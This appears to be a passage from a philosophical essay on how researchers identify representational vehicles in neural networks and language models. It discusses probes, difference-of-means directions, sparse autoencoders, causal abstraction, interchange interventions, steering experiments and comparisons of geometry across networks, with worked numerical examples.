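Both sides can be right about a good deal, because content may help researchers find a vehicle without being what makes it that vehicle. Why something counts as a vehicle at all is a separate question. The history of painkillers illustrates these distinctions. People found a useful substance in willow bark because the bark relieved pain. Chemists later worked out the substance's molecular structure, which determines whether another sample is the same substance. It counts as a painkiller because it relieves pain, but a chemist can identify it by its structure without testing its effect on pain.

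Neuroscientists do something similar when they look for memories. Mace describes how they genetically modify animals so that active neurons produce a protein that glows green under a certain light. They might use this to mark the neurons that are active while an animal forms a memory. They mark those neurons because of the memory, but a researcher can afterwards pick out the same neurons by their glow, even if she later decides that the animal remembered a smell and not a place.

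Researchers also look at what makes a neuron respond, and in a famous case they found one that responded to pictures of the actor Jennifer Aniston. Mace says that it would be better evidence of a vehicle if the neuron responded the same way the next day, and better still if a neuron in another individual did. A list of the things a neuron responds to is a non-semantic description, even if it mentions the actor, because what a state responds to isn't always what it represents, as the horse in poor light shows. But it is not an internal description. By Shea's standard, such a list would help researchers find a vehicle, but they would still have to say which of the neuron's own properties they had found.

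The distinction also clarifies a dispute about Egan's position. Mace and Roskies object that researchers presume a content before they find a vehicle. Researchers look for neural activity that correlates with that content, and then refine their ideas about the vehicle, its content and its function together. If they could not have found either one without the other, it would be odd for the vehicle to be fully real and the content a matter of convenience.

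In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan denies that her view is unstable. She regards content as a gloss that accompanies a theory and helps people understand it. Theorists want the theory to hold even in places where the gloss would not apply, including when the gloss helped them construct the theory. This is a good answer to an objection about how scientists find vehicles, because scientists can need something to make a discovery without it being part of what they discover.

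Egan's argument is less effective if content also helps to decide what counts as a vehicle. In Shea's device, the shapes and areas are equally real, and neither description is a better account of the mechanism. Egan could say that the device's use, which is a fact about the world, decides between them. But if the choice depended on what a theorist found convenient to explain, her pragmatism about content would extend to vehicles. The measurements would still be real, but whether an area was a vehicle would depend on the theorist.

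### A direction built from labelled prompts

Interpretability researchers often build a direction by taking a difference of means. They average the activation vectors for prompts that have some property, do the same for prompts that lack it, and subtract one average from the other. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and a researcher gives the model six prompts that she has labelled by whether the subject is plural or singular.

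| Label | Activation vectors | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Plural | (5, 3), (4, 6), (6, 6) | (5, 5) |
| Singular | (2, 1), (1, 0), (3, 2) | (2, 1) |

The difference is

(5, 5) − (2, 1) = (3, 4).

Its length is 5, so dividing by 5 gives the direction of length one, (0.6, 0.8). The amount of this direction in the plural average is 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7, and the amount in the singular average is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. She could set a threshold halfway between them, at 4.5. If a new prompt produces the vector (4, 5), the amount is 4 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 6.4, which is on the plural side.

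She had to know what the prompts meant to sort them and find this direction, but the direction's identity does not depend on its meaning. Suppose the three plural prompts were also the three longest. A colleague who labelled the same prompts "long" and "short" would get the same averages and therefore the same direction, (0.6, 0.8). The two researchers would be talking about the same direction even though they disagreed about what it represented.

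Now suppose that the first researcher repeats the exercise with six new prompts and gets a difference of (4, 3), which gives the direction (0.8, 0.6). The cosine similarity between the two directions is

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96.

A researcher who calls two directions "the plural direction" because she used the same labels to find both is individuating the vehicle by its meaning. She is not doing so if her reason is that the model's later layers respond to both in the same way. Papers that refer to "the" direction for some behaviour can easily shift between these two reasons. The difference matters because Braun's seven kinds of prompt produced distinct directions for the same behaviour.

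Fixing the numbers also makes it possible for the model to represent something falsely. Suppose the prompt "The key to the cabinets" produces the vector (4, 5). The amount is again 6.4, so the candidate vehicle has occurred even though the subject is singular. This could not happen if the researcher defined the vehicle as whatever state plural subjects produce. The model may not have made a mistake, because the direction may represent only that the phrase contains a plural noun, which is true. But the researcher can compare the two interpretations because she has already identified the state they both interpret.

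### Trained probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is also trained on labels, but the trained probe is only a weight for each neuron and a threshold, so anyone can apply it without knowing what the labels meant.

However, the labels do not determine which probe the researcher will get. A probe using only the first neuron, with a threshold of 3.5, would classify all six prompts above correctly. So would a probe using only the second neuron, with a threshold of 2.5, and so would the direction (0.6, 0.8) with its threshold of 4.5. But the three can disagree about new cases. The first probe classifies the vector (2, 5) as singular, and the second classifies it as plural. The third also classifies it as plural, because the amount of (0.6, 0.8) is 2 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 5.2, which is above 4.5.

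"The state that carries the information that the subject is plural" therefore does not pick out a single state, even in a layer with two neurons. A real layer has thousands of neurons, and many more directions may separate the prompts with plural subjects from the rest of a given set. Testing more prompts would rule out some of these directions, but others might remain because they carry the same information. Finding out which of those the model uses would require examining its later processing.

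Sparse autoencoders rely on meaning less than other methods of finding directions do, because they are trained without labels. A researcher names a direction afterwards, usually by reading passages in which it is especially active. Suppose she calls one "plural subjects" and then notices that it is also active for "The scissors", even when the text is about a single pair. She might rename it "subjects that take *are*", but this wouldn't change the direction's numbers, its threshold or its effects on the model.

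People can still bring meaning back in when they compare results, for example by counting directions from two autoencoders as one feature because both have been named "plural subjects". Paulo and Belrose avoided this by matching directions on their numerical similarity, which is a non-semantic standard even though someone has to choose the cut-off.

With any of the three methods, a researcher can individuate directions by their numerical components rather than their meaning. She uses meaning to find difference-of-means vectors and probes, but she doesn't need it to decide whether two of them are the same. If she decides that by their labels, she individuates the directions by meaning, whichever method she used.

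A direction that an autoencoder finds without labels may still do nothing in the model, so the lack of labels does not make it a better candidate for a vehicle. Landau and Keren argue that strong claims about what large models represent require researchers to identify the states that carry content, explain how those states contribute to success and failure at a task, and describe their causal role in the model's processing. A list of numbers can meet only the first requirement. By Shea's standard, (0.6, 0.8) would count as a vehicle for plurality only if the model used it and treating it as a representation of plurality helped explain why the model gets its verbs right.

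## What causal role a vehicle must play

A successful probe shows that a model's activation vectors vary with a property, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, but not that the model uses this variation. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that probes measure how well a state correlates with something that came before it, not what the state does afterwards. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that a vector can contain "leftover" information, which an earlier step produced and no later step uses. For instance, in "The keys to the cabinet", the vector at "cabinet" might reveal the first letter of "keys", even if that letter doesn't affect anything the model writes next.

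### What a probe can establish

A probe can compute a property that the model itself doesn't compute. For example, if the activation vectors contain only the words of a sentence in order, a large enough probe could work out which noun was the subject, even if the model never did. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) recommends small, linear probes for this reason. If a simple probe can extract a property, the model's more complex later layers should be able to extract it too.

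Failed probes are hard to interpret as well. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that people often take poor performance to mean that the property is absent. Yetman describes a case where that conclusion would have been wrong. Li and colleagues trained a language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They then trained probes to tell whether each square held a black piece, a white piece or nothing, and only the non-linear probes succeeded. When Nanda and colleagues later used the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead, linear probes worked, so the information was there in a simple form under different labels.

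A successful probe may also have detected a different property from the one it was meant to detect. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to separate true statements from false ones using the activations of the language model LLaMA. The probes did well at first, but some did worse than chance on negated versions of the same statements. The probes had probably learned something that correlated with truth in the training examples but not elsewhere.

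### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three tests for whether part of a language model represents a property. She divides the model at the state of interest. The earlier layers turn an input *s* into an activation vector *h*(*s*), and the later layers turn that vector into an output. If *D* is the set of inputs that make up a task, the model's pattern of activations for the task is

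*h*(*D*) = {*h*(*s*) : *s* is in *D*}.

Harding takes this pattern to be the vehicle. It represents a property *Z*, such as the number of the subject, if it passes these tests:

- **Information.** The pattern carries information about *Z*.
- **Use.** The model uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation.** A single vector *h*(*s*) could, at least in principle, misrepresent *Z* for its input.

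Suppose the language model BERT wrongly judges one of Harding's example sentences, "John danced waltzes across the room", to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that BERT took "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation assumes that BERT has states that vary with a word's part of speech, that it uses them to judge grammar, and that "waltzes" produced the state that verbs normally produce. The state gets its content from the pattern across many sentences, but a single occurrence of it can be wrong, much as on the combined view of types and tokens.

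Yetman's account has a similar structure. He measures information as *mutual information*, the amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

*I*(*X*, *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*).

Here *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about *X*, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains after we learn *Y*. If half of all subjects are plural, there is one bit of uncertainty about a subject's grammatical number. If a state matches the subject's number in 90% of sentences, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the state carries about 0.53 bits of information about that number.

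A state meets Yetman's information condition if it carries any information at all about the thing represented. This requirement is very weak, since almost everything in a network correlates slightly with almost everything else. His other conditions rule out more candidates. The system must be able to exploit the information, and doing so must enable it to behave robustly with respect to the thing represented. The state must also play a part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

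Yetman leaves misrepresentation out of his account. He argues that accuracy alone doesn't explain success, because a driver who reads an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost, and a driver who uses only highways will do well with a map that is wrong about all the other roads. Harding can accept both examples, because she says only that incorrect representations *typically* make performance worse. Her test also requires that error be possible, not that errors explain every failure.

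Harding and Yetman's disagreement about tasks matters more for vehicles. Harding's tests apply to one task at a time, whereas Yetman thinks a representation should help explain behaviour across a range of tasks, as a city map helps with journeys between any two points in the city. On Yetman's view, a state that carries information about plurality only when the model completes sentences would be a weaker candidate for a vehicle than one that also helps it translate or answer questions.

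Whichever account is right, testing whether a model uses a state requires intervening on that state, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) suggests editing the state for "these" from plural to singular and checking whether "apple" becomes more likely than "apples". If the model's output doesn't change, the state may be a by-product of its processing.

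### Representation and stored look-up

Yetman contrasts representation with a look-up table, a stored list that pairs inputs with outputs. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12. Some critics describe language models in roughly this way, as systems that reproduce patterns from their training text.

A look-up table also has internal states that cause its outputs. Suppose a model stored "are" as the continuation of "The keys to the cabinet" and, in a separate entry, as the continuation of "The dogs near the fence". Each entry would have a causal role, but the model would have no shared state for plural subjects. A vehicle for plurality therefore has to play the same causal role in many different sentences.

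Yetman uses two experiments to argue that language models do not always rely on stored pairs. In one, Li and colleagues retrained Othello-GPT on data that left out a quarter of the possible games. On ordinary games, 99.98% of its moves were legal, compared with 99.99% for the version trained on the full data. A list of memorised games could not have supplied so many unfamiliar moves.

In the other, Patel and Pavlick gave a language model 60 examples pairing numerical colour codes with colour names, then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the researchers paired codes and names at random. They then shifted all the pairs systematically, so that each pair was new but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model did about as well, at 36%. This suggests that it used the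 structure of the colour space, although it still failed on most questions.

Defenders of the look-up view can propose a looser kind of table, which groups similar inputs together. Such a table might translate "kitty" as *chaton*, the French for "kitten", because the two English words share several pairs of letters. Yetman replies that these groups would themselves represent features of the input. That is fair, but the groups in his example would represent spelling, not kittens. Evidence that a model goes beyond exact look-up therefore does not show that it has the vehicle a researcher was looking for.

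Yetman also denies that flexible behaviour proves that a system has representations. A driver who collects her children from school by a new route may have used a map, but she may instead have tried every road or turned right at every junction out of habit.

### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

The theory of causal abstraction makes the test for use more exact. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use the theory to say when a network carries out a particular algorithm. They restate Harding's three tests and apply them to the network states that correspond to the algorithm's variables.

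Let *L* be the network and *H* the algorithm. A mapping *τ* translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and a mapping *ω* translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. *H* is an abstraction of *L* if, for every intervention *i* that *ω* covers,

*τ*(Run(*L* after *i*)) = Run(*H* after *ω*(*i*)).

In other words, changing the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as making the corresponding change to the algorithm.

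Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs show the same relation. The answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" otherwise. One algorithm compares the objects within each pair, then checks whether the two results agree.

They also describe a small network that carries out this algorithm. Each object is coded as 0 or 1. If the first pair is (*x*₁, *x*₂), one hidden neuron has the value max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and another has the value max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁). Both are 0 if the objects match, and one of them is 1 if they differ. Two more neurons do the same for the second pair. Let *a* be the sum of the first two neurons and *b* the sum of the other two. The output is

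max(0, |*a* − *b*| − 0.99(*a* + *b*)),

where 0 means "yes" and anything higher means "no". (The paper prints the 0.99 weights as positive, but the example works only if they are negative.)

An interchange intervention runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and copies part of its internal state from the source run into the base run. Suppose each input contains two pairs of objects. In the base input, the objects in the first pair differ and those in the second match, while the source input has the reverse. The correct answer to each is "no". A researcher then reruns the base input with the first pair's neurons set to their values from the source run.

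| Run | First pair's neurons | Second pair's neurons | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: (1, 0) and (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.01 | No |
| Source: (1, 1) and (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.01 | No |
| Base with the first pair's neurons from the source | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | Yes |

The algorithm predicts this change, since it should answer "yes" when "match" is copied in for the first pair and "match" is already there for the second. The researcher cannot have transferred the answer itself, because neither of the original runs produced a "yes". This is good evidence that the two copied neurons carry the result of the first comparison and that the network uses it. To show that the algorithm is an abstraction of the network, she would have to get the result the algorithm predicts for every such swap.

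Neither neuron encodes this result alone. Suppose the base input is (1, 1) and (1, 1), and the source is (0, 1) and (1, 1). The first pair's neurons are (0, 0) in the base run and (0, 1) in the source run. If the researcher copies only the first neuron's value into the base run, the network still outputs "yes", although the algorithm predicts "no". If she copies both values, the output becomes 0.01, which is the predicted "no". The vehicle is therefore a variable that takes up two neurons.

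### From sets of neurons to directions and operations

In trained networks, a variable may not correspond to any set of whole neurons. Geiger and colleagues found no such set for the algorithm's variables in a network that had learned the same task. They found the variables after rotating the activation space, which means describing the same vectors with a different set of perpendicular axes.

A researcher can perform an interchange along one of these new axes. Suppose she wants to swap the number of the subject along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The base vector is (5, 3), from a prompt with a plural subject, and the source vector is (2, 1), from a prompt with a singular one. They contain 5.4 and 2.0 of the direction respectively. To give the base vector the source's amount, she adds

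(2.0 − 5.4) × (0.6, 0.8) = (−2.04, −2.72),

which produces (2.96, 0.28). Both neurons have changed, but the amount along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) is still 2.2. If the model now prefers "is", and the same swap works for other prompts, she has evidence for a vehicle that is spread across both neurons. This gives directions, which some theorists count as vehicle types, a causal test. The swap itself always changes a particular occurrence.

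Geiger and colleagues think vehicles can be more abstract still. They describe a circuit for the same task with two internal variables. *D*₁ records whether the objects in the first pair match. *D*₂ compares all four objects at once and records the final answer, which the output then copies. A probe would find perfect information about the first pair in *D*₁, even though nothing else in the circuit depends on *D*₁.

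Geiger and colleagues show that a suitable translation can still turn this circuit into the algorithm that compares each pair separately. To make the circuit treat the first pair as matching, a researcher sets *D*₁ to "match" and replaces the rule for *D*₂ with one that checks only the second pair. This intervention changes both the value of a state and how the circuit processes its inputs. They conclude that the vehicle for "the first pair match" would have to be an operation of this sort.

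This seems to stretch the idea of a vehicle too far. A vehicle should occur when the system runs and help cause what happens next, but nobody performs this operation in an ordinary run of the circuit. It would be more natural to say that the circuit gets the right answer without a working vehicle for the first comparison. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that many people would deny that the circuit really uses the algorithm, and attribute this to people's standards for good explanations.

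Misrepresentation raises a related problem. Suppose a network follows the algorithm on every input except one, where it treats two different objects as matching. We would like to say that it misrepresented them. But another algorithm, with an exception for that input, describes the network perfectly, and under that algorithm the network made no mistake. Geiger and colleagues point out that we can describe an error only if we sometimes prefer a simpler algorithm to a more accurate one. An interchange intervention cannot determine which of the two we should prefer.

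### Interventions on squares, positions and unspoken concepts

Othello-GPT provides a good test of whether a model uses a representation. After finding directions for "mine" and "yours", Nanda and colleagues added a vector that flipped one square from one to the other, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. Flipping a piece changes which moves are legal elsewhere, so the edit affected the model's output about more than one square.

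*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) reports a search for a similar map of the positions of objects. The researchers gave Llama 3.2, a small language model, sentences such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six spatial relations. Linear probes identified the relations almost perfectly. When the researchers reduced the probes' directions to three dimensions, those for opposites such as "left" and "right" were nearly opposite.

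In those three dimensions, the sum of the directions for two relations, such as "above" and "right", closely matched the direction for both together. The average cosine similarity was 0.99 for relations on a flat plane, but in the full activation space it was only 0.40. High similarities are easier to get with so few dimensions, so the close match is weaker evidence than it looks.

To test whether the model uses these directions, Tehenan and colleagues added one of them to the final activation vector just before the model answered a question about where an object was. They counted a trial as a success if the model answered with the word for the added direction.

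| Relation added | Successes in 100 trials |
|---|---|
| Above | 100 |
| Below | 100 |
| Left | 100 |
| Right | 79 |
| In front | 62 |
| Behind | 5 |

The overall success rate was 74.3%. Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" was harder because it is spread over several text tokens. That doesn't explain why "behind", a single word, did much worse. The probes could read all six relations, so the result for "behind" also suggests that information a probe can read may be hard to use in an intervention.

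The steering may have succeeded simply because adding the direction for "above" made the *word* "above" more likely, without changing where the model represented the object. The researchers did not use an interchange intervention, and they scored the steering by matching words. A better test would ask for a different kind of answer, such as which object is highest. If the cup is above the table and the book is above the cup, moving the cup below the table might change which object the model names.

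Work on unspoken concepts comes closer than probing does to showing what an activation vector causes. In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced the J-lens, a method that estimates how a small change in an activation vector would affect the model's final layer, averaged over many texts. The estimate is used to list the words that the vector makes the model more disposed to produce. Unlike a probe, the J-lens takes account of later processing, but an average effect does not show what a vector did on a particular occasion.

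*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) extended the J-lens to concepts of more than one text token. In one example, the model has to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, the "event horizon", without first writing "black hole". The J-lens ranked "black" eighth among the words it found in an intermediate state, and the extended method ranked "black hole" first. When Gong and colleagues replaced such concepts with others, the models' answers shifted towards those that fit the replacements. This is stronger evidence of use than the experiment on positions, because the concept they replaced is different from the answer they measured.

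### Heads that drive a task and heads that encode its concept

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found in *Causality ≠ Invariance* that the states that carry a concept most consistently are often not the ones that drive the model's behaviour. They studied seven relations between words, such as "opposite of" and "plural of", in four language models. Each relation appeared in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. They used 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, for a total of 1,050.

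They ranked the models' attention heads in two ways. For the causal ranking, they took prompts with scrambled examples, such as "house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?", and replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts. A head ranked highly if this made the right answer, "dirty", much more likely. For the second ranking, they compared each head's outputs on every pair of prompts. A head ranked highly if its outputs were similar whenever two prompts had the same relation, even if the prompts' formats differed.

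In all four models, the two rankings shared none of their top five heads, at most four of their top 20, and between 6 and 39 of their top 100.

The researchers then summed the outputs of the top heads in each ranking. The sum for the causal heads is a *function vector*, and the sum for the heads that respond consistently to the relation is a *concept vector*. For the same relation, function vectors from open-ended prompts were almost perpendicular to those from multiple-choice prompts, so they depended heavily on format.

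The effect was clear when Opiełka and colleagues used the vectors to steer a model. One prompt mixed examples of opposites with examples of French translation and ended with "salty". Without steering, the model gave the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" 2%. The table shows which output gained most when they added a vector for "opposite".

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
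|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", up 56 points | "sweet", up 49 points |
| Open-ended, French | Start of a French word, up 31 points | "sweet", up 54 points |
| Multiple choice, English | Opening bracket, up 53 points | "sweet", up 35 points |

Concept vectors gave more consistent results, but function vectors usually had larger effects when the formats matched. An earlier version of the work, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), found that a concept vector could encode the right relation even when the model answered incorrectly. It also found that concept vectors worked best when multiplied by ten, whereas function vectors worked at their normal size.

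Yetman distinguishes between information that a system *can* exploit and a state that plays a role in its behaviour. The steering results show that later layers can respond to concept vectors, but not that the models rely on these vectors at their normal strength. The causal ranking suggests that the models rely on them only a little. But the researchers replaced one head at a time. If several heads carry the same concept, changing one may have little effect because the others compensate, so a low causal rank does not prove that a head plays no causal role.

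The results make it hard to require that a vehicle both recur across contexts and cause behaviour. If the vehicle for "opposite" is whatever causes the model to perform the task, the models seem to have several vehicle types for it, one for each kind of prompt. If it is whatever stays the same across prompts, there may be one type with a much weaker effect. One content can have several vehicles, so the function vector is the better choice for explaining a particular answer. The concept vector would be an equally good candidate if removing all its heads together damaged the model's performance.

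### Effects through unused pathways

As Makelov and colleagues objected in 2024, an intervention may produce the predicted change by a route that the model does not normally use. For example, suppose one neuron is 1 after plural subjects and −1 after singular ones, but no later layer responds to it. A second neuron is 0 for every ordinary prompt, but if it were positive, a later layer would make "are" more likely. The model normally selects its verbs by a route that involves neither neuron.

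A singular prompt then gives the vector (−1, 0), and a plural prompt gives (1, 0). A probe along the direction (0.6, 0.8) separates them perfectly, with amounts of −0.6 and 0.6. To give the singular prompt the plural amount, a researcher adds

1.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.72, 0.96),

which produces (−0.28, 0.96). The second neuron is now active, and "are" becomes more likely. The direction seems to pass the tests for information and use, but one of its neurons has no effect and the other never varies in ordinary runs.

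Interchange interventions offer some protection, because they copy values that occur on real inputs, whereas steering can add any amount. But the interchange in this example copied an amount that occurs in an ordinary run, 0.6, and still created a vector that does not, (−0.28, 0.96). A researcher should check the whole vector that her intervention creates. She could also copy the entire vector from the plural run, which gives (1, 0) and has no effect on the verb. It would be suspicious if copying part of a state had a larger effect than copying all of it.

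A defender of the intervention can reply that almost every direction has some part that later layers ignore, so having one is no reason to reject a direction. The second neuron might also be active for prompts outside the test, perhaps questions. In that case the researcher would have found a real mechanism and been wrong only about when it operates. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the claim depend on what happens in ordinary runs. There is good reason to call the direction a vehicle in questions if the second neuron varies with number there and removing it damages the model's choice of verb, but not if the neuron never varies.

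Removing a state may not reveal its causal role because, as Yetman notes, another cause may be enough to produce the same result. For example, lightning and a kitchen fire might each be enough to burn down a house. Researchers can test for this in a language model by repeating the run and removing the possible causes separately and together. They can also use Harding's proposed control, which checks whether probes for other properties still work after the intervention. If changing the representation of grammatical number also destroys information about tense, the two contents may share a vehicle.

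### Mappings that fit any algorithm

Causal abstraction depends on a mapping between the network and the algorithm, and a flexible enough mapping can make the test too easy to pass. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, an unrestricted mapping can match any network with any algorithm. As Geiger and colleagues summarise them, these assumptions are that the network gives the right outputs for the task, is large enough for the algorithm to fit, and has layers that lose almost no information.

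The result is less surprising if we think of the mapping as a powerful probe. When a layer keeps all the information in the input, the mapping can recover the input and calculate the value of any variable the algorithm uses. The mapping then performs computation that we wanted to attribute to the network.

Geiger and colleagues accept that such a network implements the algorithm, because the mapping would in principle allow precise control of the network's behaviour, but they deny that this always gives a good explanation. That answer may be enough for a theory of computation, but realists about vehicles need more. If every network implements every suitable algorithm, and every variable in those algorithms counts as a vehicle, then each network has vehicles for almost anything, so finding one tells us very little.

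The obvious restriction is to allow only linear mappings, such as the rotation in the pairs task. This is reasonable because each layer begins by multiplying its inputs by weights, so it can easily read information in a linear form. But Sutter and colleagues point out that causal abstraction does not require linearity, so the restriction depends on an assumption about how networks store information.

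The assumption of linearity is also probably too strict. The recurrent networks Csordás and colleagues studied stored symbols non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained language model with a non-linear causal variable, but the curved path Sarfati and colleagues found in Llama may be an example. Moving along the curve changed the predicted average more cleanly than moving in a straight line did.

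A better restriction would limit the mapping's complexity and test it on new cases. The mapping should be simple enough that the network's later layers could plausibly read the state in the same way. Researchers should also fix the mapping using one set of inputs, then use it unchanged to predict the effects of interventions on inputs of a different kind. In support of the second requirement, Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues, who used only linear mappings and found that the variables they located helped predict a model's behaviour on new versions of a task. For example, a model that can tell whether a price in Canadian dollars falls within a range might use the same variables for a price in Turkish lira.

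A researcher could find a direction for grammatical number using simple statements such as "The keys to the cabinet are old". She would then swap the values along that direction in questions, and in sentences where a long clause separates the subject from its verb. There would be no reason to expect a mapping that merely fitted the original sentences to predict the verbs in the new ones. If the swaps still changed "are" to "is" and left the rest of the sentence unchanged, she would have good evidence that the model itself uses the direction to represent number.

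## Whether different systems can share a vehicle type

Two networks that learn the same task usually end up with different weights, so a list of one network's weights can't explain the other's success. If both networks have the same vehicle types, one explanation covers both: each turns its inputs into states of those types, then turns those states into correct answers. Shea made this kind of shared explanation an aim of his theory. It is also an important advantage of types over tokens, because a token is a single occurrence in one run of one network.

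The common success needs more explanation than a sceptic might think. Researchers kept adjusting both sets of weights until the answers were right, but that doesn't tell us how either network works, or why both also get new examples right. Similarly, a factory that scraps every inaccurate clock will sell only accurate ones, whatever is inside them. One clock may have a swinging pendulum and another a vibrating crystal, but at a more general level they work in the same way, by counting the beats of something that oscillates steadily. A shared vehicle type would have to be similarly general enough to apply to both networks, but specific enough to explain how they work.

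Evidence that two networks share a vehicle type can be more or less demanding. The networks may arrange their states in a similar pattern, or a researcher may be able to train a translation from one network's states to the other's. The most demanding evidence is that a translated state serves the same function in the second network as the original did in the first.

### A network and its rotated copy

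Suppose one layer of network A has two neurons, and a researcher gives the network two inputs with plural subjects and two with singular subjects. Network B is a copy of A with its activation vectors rotated by 45 degrees, so a vector (*x*, *y*) in A becomes

((*x* − *y*)/√2, (*x* + *y*)/√2)

in B.

| Input | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| First plural | (2, 0) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| Second plural | (2.2, 0.1) | (1.48, 1.63) |
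| First singular | (0, 2) | (−1.41, 1.41) |
| Second singular | (0.1, 2.1) | (−1.41, 1.56) |

In A, the second neuron separates the two groups, with activations of 0 and 0.1 for the plural inputs and 2 and 2.1 for the singular ones. In B, the second neuron doesn't separate them, with activations of 1.41 and 1.63 for the plural inputs and 1.41 and 1.56 for the singular ones. Someone who compared the networks neuron by neuron would conclude that A's second neuron had no counterpart in B. Neuroscientists have a similar difficulty when they compare brains with computer models. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) describes the problem of deciding which units of a model correspond to which channels of brain data, such as recordings from single cells.

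The distances between the vectors are the same in both networks. The two plural vectors are about 0.22 apart and the two singular vectors about 0.14 apart, while every plural vector is at least 2.8 from every singular one. If vehicles are clusters, as Shea proposed, A and B have the same two vehicle types.

The two networks can also use their vectors in the same way. Suppose A's next layer has the weights (1, −1), and the network writes "are" if the result is positive and "is" if it is negative. For the first plural input, the result is 2 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 2. Rotating the weights along with the vectors gives B the weights (1.41, 0), and its result is 1.41 × 1.41 + 1.41 × 0 ≈ 2. The results match for the other three inputs too.

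The two sets of weights do the same job but point in different directions, with a cosine similarity of only 0.71. Comparing the numbers in two networks therefore doesn't show whether they share a direction, and if their layers differ in size, the cosine similarity is undefined. Even within a single model, Braun's steering vectors pointed in different directions but tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. Using sparse autoencoders to look for matching directions would add another difficulty, since two autoencoders trained on the same model often learn different features.

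Suppose network C has the same activation vectors as B, but its next layer has the weights (0, 1). That layer gives 1.41 and 1.63 for the plural inputs and 1.41 and 1.56 for the singular ones, so C would output "are" every time. C's clusters are as clear as B's, but its next layer doesn't use the difference between them. Two networks can therefore have identical geometry even though their states play different causal roles.

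### Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks

Separately trained networks are unlikely to be exact rotations of each other. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, proposed a way to measure how similar their geometry is. They calculated the distance between every pair of activation vectors in each network, then the correlation between the two networks' lists of distances. Each distance belongs to a known pair of inputs, so the lists line up even if the networks have different numbers of neurons. Networks A and B have six distances each, and the correlation between their lists is 1, as it is for A and C.

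Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to classify 627 colour samples as red, yellow, green, blue or purple. That many samples give 627 × 626 / 2 = 196,251 distances for each network. The researchers wanted to imitate species with different sense organs, so they coded the samples in four ways:

- The *real* coding gave the network 12 readings of the light at different wavelengths, as numbers between 0 and 1.
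- The *binary* coding turned each reading into eight binary digits.
- The *gaussian* coding spread each reading over five neurons, each of which responded most strongly to a different value.
- The *sequential* coding left out the light and gave only the sample's number in the database, with one neuron for each digit.

In the sequential coding, sample 245 is as close to sample 345 as it is to sample 244. The coding still contained some information about colour, because the database listed all the reds first, then all the yellows, and so on.

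In their first experiment, Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks on each coding, starting from different random weights. Every network had three hidden neurons. In the second experiment, they varied the number of hidden neurons from one to ten and used only the sequential coding and a longer version of the real coding. Networks with one or two hidden neurons failed to learn the task.

| Networks compared | Hidden neurons | Correlation between distances |
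|---|---|---|
| Same coding, different starting weights | 3 | Above 0.87 |
| Real, binary and gaussian codings with one another | 3 | Above 0.8 |
| Real coding, different sizes | 3 to 10 | 0.93 on average |
| Sequential coding, different sizes | 3 to 10 | 0.93 on average |
| Real coding with sequential coding | 3 to 10 | About 0.3 |

These results are good evidence that networks can develop the same geometry from different starting weights and with different numbers of neurons. The networks had not simply copied their inputs, because the average correlation between a hidden layer and its inputs was only 0.23 for the real coding and 0.33 for the sequential one.

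The evidence that the geometry survives a change of coding is weaker. Before any training, the distances in the real and gaussian codings already had a correlation of nearly 1, and those in the binary coding had a correlation of about 0.6 with both. The sequential coding was almost uncorrelated with the others, so it was the strongest test. In the first experiment, networks trained on it resembled the others somewhat less. In the second, their correlation with networks trained on the real coding was no higher than the correlation between a network and its own inputs. Laakso and Cottrell thought this was probably because they had trained these networks for less time. Shea reports a more positive result from their fuller study in 2000, which compared the rank order of the distances and found high scores for every pair of networks with at least three hidden neurons.

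The hidden layer is the only route from these networks' inputs to their outputs, so whatever separates the colours there must play a causal role. The finer geometry, such as whether one shade of red is closer to the yellows than another is, might not.

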